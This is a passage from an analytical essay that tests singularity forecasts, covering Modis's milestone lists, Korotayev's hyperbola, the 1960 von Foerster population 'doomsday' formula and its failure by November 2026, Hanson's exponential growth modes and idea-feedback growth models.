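In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed the list he had used three years earlier. He now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023. This study covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire onward. He drew them from 128 events on lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, himself and a colleague, and ChatGPT, with a few additions from other scientists. He again finds a bell curve that peaks at about the present, and he expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

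AI arrived ten years before 2033, his forecast for the next milestone, though he deserves some credit for naming achievements in AI among the things that might make up that milestone. The gap after the Internet was 28 years, compared with 38 on his logistic curve and 14 on the exponential, so the logistic came closer. But the last three gaps on the new list are 55, 44 and 28 years, so milestones were still becoming more frequent. The supposed peak coincided with the Internet on the old list and falls just before AI on the new one, and no value on either list lies on the declining side of the bell.

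The new list also undermines the claim that nothing had happened by 2021. The full entry for its latest milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Before 2021, Facebook had more than two billion users, and neural networks had transformed image recognition and beaten the best human Go players. Modis can answer that he dates a milestone from when society begins to feel a significant impact. But he also writes that people recognized the importance of most milestones instantly, and he gives AI as an example, even though his own earlier paper had not recognized it.

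A generous judge might therefore find one or two milestones between 2009 and 2021, perhaps social media with smartphones, and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Finding five would be much harder, since each would have to rank with the Industrial Revolution and three would have to fall between 2018 and 2021. Saying there were none would be too strong, but there were far fewer than the five the steep curve predicts, which is enough to reject it. This shortfall doesn't confirm the bell curve, because slower acceleration would also have produced fewer than five.

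### How little a ratchet changes the odds

A more basic objection is that the ratchet, even if real, doesn't support the prediction of a turning point. Evidence favors a hypothesis only to the extent that we would expect it more if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and we would expect to see a past ratchet whether or not a turning point is near.

Suppose that someone initially gives a 10 percent probability to a sudden break within the next century. If a break is near, they are certain to find a ratchet in the past. If no break is near, they still have a 90 percent chance of finding one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a break after they find the ratchet is

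(0.10 × 1.0)/(0.10 × 1.0 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.10/0.91 ≈ 0.11.

The discovery raises the probability from 10 percent to 11 percent.

These numbers are only illustrations, but there are good reasons to set the 90 percent figure high. The mechanisms that could produce a ratchet, such as cells that can no longer live without their mitochondria or states that must match their neighbors' armies, work the same way whatever happens in the next century. An observer in the age of the dinosaurs, or in the year 1000, could also have looked back on a long accumulation of complexity, and no sudden break came in the century that followed. The ratchet would raise the probability of a break from 10 percent to 50 percent only if we expected to see a ratchet in just 11 percent of the cases where no break was near.

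Acceleration would be better evidence that a break is near, because growth could instead be steady or slowing. If we would see acceleration half the time when no break was near, the same calculation would give a probability of 18 percent. Evidence of a feedback strong enough to cause a break could raise the figure further, but the ratchet doesn't imply that such a feedback exists.

### Where the starting probability comes from

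The calculation began with a probability of 10 percent, which has no particular justification. A base rate, meaning how often such events have happened before, could provide a better figure. That figure depends almost entirely on which events we count as similar, a choice statisticians call the reference class. The table assumes that events in each class occur at a constant average rate.

| Reference class | Events | Period | Chance of another per century |
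|---|---|---|---|
| Major transitions (the original list) | 8 | 4 billion years | 2 in 10 million |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 10,000 years | About 2 percent |
| Modis's milestones from the Industrial Revolution to the Internet | 4 | 534 years, counted from the Renaissance | About 53 percent |

The second figure is 100,000 times the first. Someone who expects the next step to come from human invention has good reason to prefer human history, since mitochondria and steam engines don't share a cause. But two events are a very small sample. Even if the rate has been constant, they are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 7 percent per century. If the rate has been rising (premise 4), an average over 10,000 years understates the present rate.

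The classes also contain different kinds of event. Modis's milestones are frequent because he counts developments like the radio and the Internet, so 53 percent is the chance of another development of that sort. A turning point has to be more sudden than the changes that led up to it, and most events on these lists are not. The change to farming, for example, took thousands of years in some regions. The change to industry is the strongest candidate, and if it were the only turning point in 10,000 years, the middle figure would halve to about 1 percent.

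Finding a ratchet would barely change these differences. With the same likelihoods as before, it would raise a starting probability of 2 percent to 2.2 percent, and one of 2 in 10 million to about 2.2 in 10 million.

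## Whether the milestone curve reflects history or the choice of milestones

Modis's milestones gave the highest of the base rates just discussed. They are also the data behind Korotayev's hyperbola and one of Kurzweil's charts. All three uses assume the dates show how fast history was moving, but they may show only how people choose events for a list.

### How to get a straight line from any history

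Suppose someone writing in 2000 lists great events and, perhaps without noticing, chooses each one to be half as far from the present as the one before.

| Years ago | Years to next event | Events per year | Years ago × events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.0003125 | 2 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.000625 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.00125 | 2 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.005 | 2 |

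The last column is always 2, so the rate is 2 divided by the event's age. More generally, if an event happened a years ago and the next one is k times nearer to the present:

- The next event happened a/k years ago.
- The gap between them is a − a/k = a(1 − 1/k).
- On logarithmic axes, log(gap) = log(a) + log(1 − 1/k). This is a straight line with a slope of 1, whatever the value of k.
- The rate is 1/gap = [k/(k − 1)]/a. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite when a is 0, on the day the person wrote the list.

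The derivation uses only the spacing of the dates, so it doesn't matter what the events were. For example, Modis's original 2002 paper put techniques for starting fire 19,200 years ago and agriculture 11,000 years ago. The table in his later paper accidentally swaps the two events, and the curve is exactly the same.

### Whether the numbers match

With k = 2, the numerator k/(k − 1) is 2, and Korotayev's fit to Modis's list gave 2.054. These values are comparable because both the derivation above and Korotayev's fit assign each rate to the start of its gap. Using the middle of the gap would change the derived numerator to (k + 1)/(2(k − 1)), or 1.5 for k = 2. Korotayev mentions in a note that, according to Alexey Fomin's calculations, using the middle would bring his constant closer to 1 than to 2.

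The other check is whether k is about 2 in these lists. The table gives the average k for each list, with ages counted back from Korotayev's singular dates, 2029 and 2027. Korotayev's exponents, 1.003 and 1.01, are close to 1, but over billions of years the small difference affects the constant. The last column therefore gives the constant that best fits the dates when the exponent is exactly 1.

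| List | Average k | k/(k − 1) | Best-fitting constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Panov | 2.65 | 1.61 | 1.67 |

The constants are about what the spacing of the events alone would produce. If the time remaining before the turning point shrinks by a factor of k from one event to the next, any k between 1.9 and 3 gives a constant between 1.5 and 2.1. Korotayev was impressed that two unrelated lists gave such similar constants, but the similarity shows only that both compilers chose a new event each time the remaining time had shrunk to between about a half and a third.

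The curve could still reflect history, because a real process whose stages kept shortening by the same factor would produce the same dates. But we can't tell from the straight line whether the spacing came from history or from the person who made the list.

### Random dates

Dates chosen at random, without reference to history, can produce gaps that shrink in proportion to age. Suppose a computer picks 27 dates at random, with the same chance of landing between 10 and 100 years ago as between 1 billion and 10 billion years ago. With an average of three dates per factor of ten, the median wait after an event a million years ago is about 410,000 years, and after an event a thousand years ago it is about 410 years. For a list this long, a straight line through the points on logarithmic axes would typically have an R² of about 0.97.

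Korotayev's R² of 0.999 is better than that. His formula typically misses a gap in Modis's list by about 20 percent, while with random dates it would typically miss by a factor of nearly 3. So the milestones are much more regular than random dates, and this needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is the way Modis built the list. He merged related events from his sources into clusters, which removes most of the very short gaps that random dates would contain. The older clusters also span more time. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first reptiles, more than 200 million years later, while another combines the car, the radio and the airplane, which appeared within about 20 years. If he had listed the car (1886) and the radio (about 1895) separately, the gap between them would have been about 9 years, while Korotayev's formula predicts about 70.

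*A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, makes the same complaint about the chart Kurzweil drew from his own choice of events. That chart treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single milestone. Listed separately, about 15 years apart, they would not fit the line.

### Lists from 1500 and 1900

If the spacing of the milestones comes from the list-maker's habits, people making lists in earlier centuries should have found a singularity near their own time. The table shows two imaginary lists, with modern dates for the early events, although nobody knew those dates in 1500.

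| Event | Date | 1500 list | 1900 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8000 BCE | Yes | Yes |
| Writing | 3200 BCE | Yes | Yes |
| Coins | 600 BCE | Yes | Yes |
| End of the western Roman Empire | 476 | Yes | Yes |
| University of Bologna | 1088 | Yes | Yes |
| Black Death | 1347 | Yes | No |
| Printing press | 1450 | Yes | Yes |
| Columbus reaches America | 1492 | Yes | No |
| Newton's *Principia* | 1687 | | Yes |
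| Steam locomotive | 1804 | | Yes |
| Telegraph | 1844 | | Yes |
| Telephone | 1876 | | Yes |

Fitting Korotayev's simplified formula, C/(t* − t), to the 1500 list gives a singular date of about 1530 and a constant of 1.84. For the 1900 list, the date is about 1908 and the constant is 2.14. The singular date for the 1500 list falls 30 years after 1500, much as the date for Modis's list falls 29 years after its present, the year 2000. A fitted date falls too late when the latest gaps are longer than the spacing of the older events would suggest. That could easily happen, because people find it hard to recognize which recent events will matter.

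These lists, whose events were picked for their spacing, show that history offers enough plausible milestones for someone in almost any period to make such a list. They aren't evidence that Modis or Panov picked events this way. The *Cute Gimmick* post gives a shorter list as seen from 1906: the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railroad 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The post's joke is that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945. Korotayev's formula gives an even earlier date, in the early 1910s.

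Testing whether the curve is an artifact of the choice of milestones requires lists that people made in the past. Cutting the recent entries off a modern list would not be a good substitute. If the gaps between milestones keep halving toward 2000, the gaps between those before 1500 still follow that pattern after the later entries are removed.

### What the critics said, and Kurzweil's replies

Before Kurzweil's book appeared, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) asked in *Postscript Re* whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration would wind down. He also recalled that in the 1960s one could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements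 that followed, and predicted a singularity of moral progress in about 1969.

Lanier thought these trends were real, but that something had interrupted or limited each one. His examples therefore show the danger of extending a trend more clearly than they show bias in Kurzweil's list. The space example comes closest to showing bias, because a different choice of missions would reverse the conclusion.

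Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI, objected to the chart. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he pointed out that it stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. By the arithmetic above, he would have got the same result on any other day, since with k = 2 the gap after an event two weeks old is always one week.

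Kurzweil replied by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot", meaning a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. He noted that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future. He thought one could extend a straight line only on a plot with calendar time on the horizontal axis, and only after checking that the growth won't run into a limit. He said the chart was meant to show that change had accelerated in the past.

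Kurzweil is right about the axis. But if the chart can't be extended, it can't be the "Countdown to Singularity" he called it. His alternative plot doesn't help much with the milestone data either, because the milestone rates don't form a straight line on it. Korotayev avoids the problem by measuring time back from a date he estimates from the data. His formula can be extended, but it still depends on how the listed milestones are spaced.

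The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized Drum's point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly's claim that any log-log graph would produce this result is too strong, because if great events had come every 100 years, the gaps would form a horizontal line, with no singularity anywhere. His conclusion about Franklin also assumes that Franklin would have chosen fewer events from the more distant past, in the same way we do.

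Kelly also calls the curve exponential, and an exponential curve looks the same at every point. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted this but said that smooth growth can still have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a logarithmic plot, but it changed the world. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it also means that evidence for a coming transformation must concern what a technology can do at a given size, and a list of past milestones doesn't provide that.

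When Kelly reissued his essay in 2026, readers raised a related objection. One argued that a phase transition is a change in how things are organized and need not involve a change in rate. A reply, apparently from Kelly, agreed and said that such a transition could come "any day now". Showing that the curve is an artifact would remove a reason to expect a break on a particular date, but it would not be evidence against a break.

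### The defense from independent lists

In his book, Kurzweil anticipated the objection that the straight line depended on his own choice of events. He denied that it did and plotted fifteen lists together as evidence, including lists from Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points form a thick band because the dates differ between lists, but the band still slopes the same way. Two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own compilations, so they aren't additional independent evidence.

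Modis drew on thirteen data sets, and Panov worked independently of him. This is a strong defense against the charge that one person picked events to suit a theory, but a weak one against a bias that every compiler shared. They all looked back from around the end of the twentieth century, which could have skewed their lists in the same way, however independently they worked.

There are good reasons to expect a bias toward recent milestones. The *Cute Gimmick* post points out that people know and care more about recent periods, so they forget most of what would have seemed important to someone in the Old Stone Age. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber found that the intervals between notable events over 40,000 years (which he expressed as 2⁹ lifetimes) seemed to converge to zero within a few decades. He asked whether this was only a by-product of "the way humans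 allocate memory space to past events".

Libraries allocate space in a similar way. Modis's sources included an article on the early universe, a book on human evolution and another on the first humans up to 10,000 BCE. If a compiler takes a handful of events from each of several works covering successively shorter periods, the combined list will have roughly the same number of events for each factor of ten in time, as in the random model described above. This can happen even if no author is biased within their own subject.

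Some of Modis's milestones do seem to have been chosen for their dates. He includes the first orangutans, 16.6 million years ago, with the same assumed importance as the origin of life. It is hard to see why, unless he needed something between the first hominids and the split between humans and chimpanzees. He calls his universe "anthropic" and writes that, in a way, "the human point of view is all that counts". That is a reasonable basis for a history of what matters to us, but even before anyone looks at the evidence, it makes milestones very likely to cluster in the recent past.

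The differences between the lists can support either side. Korotayev stresses that Modis and Panov chose largely different events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and still produced nearly the same curve. This suggests that they shared a habit of spacing milestones in a certain way, because two careful compilers should have found more of the same events if there had been a definite series of revolutions. But if important events really have become more frequent, two people could also pick different samples and find the same rise.

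Recency bias cannot explain all of the acceleration. Cities and steam engines did not exist a million years ago, so their absence from that part of the curve is real. Chaisson's estimates of energy use per person, which don't depend on a list of milestones, also rise at an increasing rate. The bias mainly undermines the claims that the acceleration follows a hyperbola across billions of years and that the hyperbola's singular date reflects history rather than the choice of milestones.

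### How to tell the difference

Researchers could score events by a rule they fix before looking at any dates. For inventions, the rule might be that at least a tenth of the people alive used the invention, or something made with it, within 100 years. They would have to apply the rule to every candidate in a large catalogue, ideally using descriptions without dates. The count would have to stop a century ago because later inventions have not had their full 100 years. It would miss the period forecasters care about most, but it could show whether the rate of milestones had been rising before then.

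The rule must also treat all periods alike. But the fossil record is patchier for older rocks, and archaeologists find few wooden tools from the distant past, so even a fair rule could find too few early events. It would be best to start with a period that has good records throughout. In Korotayev's formula, the rate of milestones rises nearly sixfold between 1800 and 1990. The *Cute Gimmick* post suggests instead that a major invention has come every 15 to 20 years since the Industrial Revolution. A fixed rule could check this casual judgment.

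The five transitions in the earlier section on fossils illustrate how much the choice of criterion matters for the history of life. They are fairly evenly spaced, while Modis's list has eight milestones between a billion years ago and the first stone tools. Both lists trace the path to humans, but only Modis's longer list produces a hyperbola.

Historians could also collect chronologies published in, say, 1750, 1850 and 1900 and fit Korotayev's formula to each. The singular date should move forward with the publication date if the curve comes from compilers' habits, and stay roughly where it is if the curve comes from history, although the older lists would give less precise estimates.

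The existing calculations are too few and too different in method to settle this. In 1909, Henry Adams calculated two dates, one only twelve years ahead and the other more than a century ahead. Panov's own method gave a date a few months after he presented his results.

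## A fitted curve tested: world population and November 2026

Predictions about population are easier to test than predictions about milestones, because people disagree about what counts as a milestone. In 1960, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population and found that the curve became infinite in late 2026, a date that has now passed.

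The population formula is a cleaner test than a list of milestones because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important enough to include. The formula also gives a population for every year, so its predictions could fail long before its final date. The researchers published it 66 years before that date, whereas Panov presented his only months ahead. However, the early population figures are rough because there was no world census in the Middle Ages.

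### The paper of 1960

Most population models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that humans might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming hazards and producing food, and so grow faster.

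Let N be the population and a its growth rate per person, meaning births minus deaths. Their model was:

- a = a₀N^(1/k)
- N′ = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)
- N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here a₀, k and K are constants, and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. If k were very large, the growth rate would hardly depend on population, and growth would be almost exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues tentatively suggested a weak dependence of this kind. They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

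N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Because k was so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubled its growth rate, which is the rule Kremer later derived from population and technology. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date was fairly safe because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. But this percentage compares the remaining years with the years since the time of Christ, a span that has no bearing on how far the trend can continue. The extrapolation was much larger when measured in people, since the formula put the 2020 population at nearly ten times that of 1958.

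### What they meant as a joke

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The paper also extends the curve backward, which puts a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that his papers show an early version in which humanity would "choke" to death. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe people would multiply to infinity.

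The subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted people to prevent such growth by roughly halving the birth rate, using a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". But they were serious about the feedback between population and technology, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

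### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors defended it in print. In 1962, Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

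Dorn was wrong about the timing. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two later checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The table shows why Umpleby chose that title. The actual populations come from Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026), Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) and Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires.

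| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Required growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | Just under 8 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The actual population fell below the curve in about 1993 or 1994, roughly halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted date. Until then the formula had done well. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who points out that the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which had repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

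The demographers nevertheless understood better why the curve had to fail. One of their objections, reported in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. That's true, but the formula doesn't predict such a short doubling time until the spring of 2025. The birth rate sets a more realistic limit, which applies much earlier. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had continued and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.5 percent a year, and the formula predicts faster growth than that from 1999 onward.

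### The link that broke

The model's feedback depends on better technology producing faster population growth. This link held for most of history, because people who could grow more food could keep more children alive.

The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the formula was based on a misunderstanding of where growth came from. Sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs had kept more children alive; families had not begun to have many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive, so the same advances later helped to slow growth. Richer countries also had more schooling, more city dwellers and better contraception, all of which tend to reduce births, and after the 1960s more people and more wealth no longer meant more births.

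According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the growth rate peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, only three years after the paper appeared, and then declined. Bradshaw (2026) describes the same reversal as a shift from a "facilitation phase", in which growth sped up as population increased, to a "negative phase", in which it slowed.

Birth data showed the slowdown in growth much earlier than the fitted curve did. Anyone who checked only the total population would have missed it for three decades. In 1963 growth was well above the 1.5 or 1.6 percent that the formula required, so the population moved ahead of the curve and stayed there even as growth slowed. When Umpleby reported in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule, the growth rate had been declining for 24 years.

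### How old the hyperbola is

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, went back to the population data, using modern estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found several periods:

- From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and the population tripled about every 3,000 years.
- From 3000 BCE to about 1700, it was faster than exponential, but followed a curve that would not become infinite until the year 3130.
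- From about 1700 to 2000, it was close to a hyperbola, 263 billion/(2030 − t).
- After 2000, the population fell below this hyperbola.

If Yakovenko is right, the 1960 curve fits the past two thousand years less well than it seemed to. It gives 95 million people for the year 1, whereas his curve gives about 190 million. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also limits the good fit to about 290 years of the industrial era, and dates its end to about six decades ago, much earlier than Yakovenko does but close to when the growth rate peaked.

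The result also affects the claim by von Foerster and colleagues in 1960 that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the predicted date would have been stable over the centuries, unlike a singular date that moves later when the list of milestones is compiled later. But on Yakovenko's figures, someone who fitted the data up to 1700 would have missed the date by about 1,100 years. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which an observer in 200 BCE extends Neolithic trends and expects today's population by the year 1000. The early population estimates are too uncertain to show exactly what past observers would have found, but they give little support to a fixed date. Korotayev's comparison of population with milestones is also less persuasive if the population curve has pointed to the 2020s only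 since about 1700.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population. This fits his explanation but doesn't show which caused which, since more people also burn more fuel. If he is right, the growth depended on a particular source of energy as well as on the number of people cooperating.

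His own forecast repeats some of the risk. He replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + τ²),

where C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. The added τ² keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. It then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, the level the formula gives for 1998. The fall mirrors the rise because the formula is symmetrical, and no evidence about future births or deaths went into it. The United Nations already puts the population at about 8.3 billion and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so his peak is not yet refuted, but it looks unlikely. Bradshaw's model gives 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. These forecasts draw on much the same history, and they differ by billions of people.

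### After 13 November 2026

Several writers marked the date. Pielke, who studies how people use predictions, observed that von Foerster and colleagues had in a sense shown that the trend could not last another century, and that it had not lasted. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen summed this up well when he told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) called the model exponential, but an exponential curve has no final date.

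The formula seemed to fit two thousand years of data and outperformed professional projections for decades afterward, but this did not show that its mechanism would last. Its success was evidence about the next twenty or thirty years, but much weaker evidence about 2026, because by then the feedback would have had to produce growth far beyond anything in the data. A second hyperbola has failed in a similar way. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* describes this curve, which matches world economic output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly but becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. Neither failure shows that acceleration can't resume.

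The blogger Scott Alexander, who credits most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that it could. On his account, the feedback between population and invention drove both population and economic growth until about 1960. Then people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and economic growth stopped accelerating too. Machines had already replaced much human labor, he says, but they could not invent things.

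Artificial intelligence might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If machines could do research, a society could use its wealth to build more of them, and their inventions would create more wealth. The supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many children people wanted or how quickly children grow up. Alexander calls his argument very speculative and expects that some other bottleneck would eventually slow the process.

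His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failed date rules out a future acceleration. But he overstates the regularity of the past when he claims that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy could have predicted a singularity around the early twenty-first century. Before modern times, economic output mostly rose and fell with population, and Yakovenko's pre-industrial curve points to the year 3130. The old curve also still can't predict the date of a future acceleration, because the constants in the 1960 formula describe how quickly human populations once grew. A feedback through machines would depend on how well the machines did research and how quickly people could build them, and estimates of past population don't contain that information.

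## What must be added before a sudden break follows

Predicting a sudden break requires a premise beyond a ratchet or a fitted curve. The usual ones are that past growth came in jumps, that growth leads to more growth, and that intelligence can improve itself.

### Growth in separate modes

A hyperbola represents history as one smooth acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson proposed instead that the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time and then switches to a much higher one. He used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. Because nobody recorded output for most of that time, the estimates rely on the assumption that consumption per person stayed roughly constant until recent centuries, which makes early output roughly proportional to population.

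Hanson fitted the series with three exponential curves, which he called hunting, farming and industry. For comparison he added an older trend, the growth of the largest animal brains since the Cambrian.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times |
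| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In this version of the model, neighboring modes can compete with or complement each other. Hunters and farmers competed for land and labor, so farming replaced hunting abruptly. Farming and industry complement each other, so the switch between them is slow and only reaches its midpoint in 2020.

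If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, its doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated when it might arrive by assuming that the economy grows by similar amounts within each mode, and got dates from 1976 to 2120 depending on how he measured that growth. In his example, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040.

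He also suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or until some technology becomes cheap enough. The new mode should then exist on a small scale before it takes over. The number of scientific journals, for example, doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Someone trying to find the next mode would look for an activity that already doubles in weeks, but most such activities slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy. A real one might also be hard to spot, because a sector that made up a millionth of the economy and doubled every 2.3 weeks would be as large as the rest of the economy after 46 weeks if nothing slowed it.

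### How much the jumps can support

Only two of the three similarly sized jumps in the table count, because the other involves brain size, which isn't economic output. The first of those two depends on very little data, since Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE.

The size of the jumps also depends on the formula fitted to the data. Hanson found that a simple sum of four exponential curves fit almost as well. Industry then splits into two modes, the first doubling every 58 years and the second every 15. The last two speed-ups become about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from less than three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced an early version online, gave a range of one month to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would be extraordinary, but it would give governments and workers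 far more time to adjust than one that doubled every two weeks.

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the switch to industry around 2060. Later data allow a test of the version of this model with the midpoint at 2020, which implies that the economy should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019. It took the whole 19 years to double, according to figures that David Roodman used in a later study. This modest miss casts doubt on the 6.3-year doubling time, from which Hanson derived the forecast of weeks.

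In May 2000 Hanson wrote that it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. By December he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. The later wording is closer to what two jumps can support, because they show that an economy's growth rate can rise a great deal but not what makes it rise or whether the conditions for another rise exist.

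In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky notes that growth since the Industrial Revolution could be a new mode, as Hanson reads it, or the latest part of a continuous acceleration. If the acceleration is continuous, a forecaster needs to know what drives it.

### When output feeds back into ideas

Economists usually answer that ideas raise output and output pays for the search for more ideas. Let A be the stock of ideas, Y output and R research effort, and hold the other inputs fixed for now:

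1. Output is proportional to the stock of ideas: Y = aA.
2. A constant share of output pays for research: R = sY.
3. Research produces new ideas: A′ = bR^λ · A^φ.
4. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives A′ = cA^r, where r = λ + φ and c combines the constants.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, it takes more and more research to keep the stock of ideas growing at the same percentage rate. The percentage growth rate of A is cA^(r − 1), so as A grows, this rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

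| r | Growth rate after A doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41 percent higher | Infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | Unchanged | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 29 percent lower | Slowing growth, eventually in proportion to t² |

When r is 2, this is the hyperbola from the first section. Even when r is above the threshold, a break can be centuries away. If A is now growing at a rate g, it becomes infinite in the formula after 1/[(r − 1)g] years. At 2 percent growth a year, that is 100 years when r is 1.5 and 500 years when r is 1.1.

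The feedback becomes stronger if output also pays for more workers, machines and education. Roodman gives an example in which output equals technology multiplied by the combined amount of other inputs, and everything starts at 1. In the first generation, people use their output to raise both technology and the other inputs from 1 to 2, so output becomes 4. In the second, they add 4 to each, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. In the third, they add 36 to each, and output becomes 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 49 in the third.

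Yet output in this example never becomes infinite, because each round takes a generation and only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Forethought shows that this holds for any feedback whose rounds have a minimum length, however much each round adds. A mathematical singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. They do if each round takes half as long as the one before, like the doubling times of the hyperbola in the first section. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

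Higher output no longer brings more people, so it is unclear whether today's economy has a feedback this strong. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute very well for labor, because people can use output to build more machines that produce more output.

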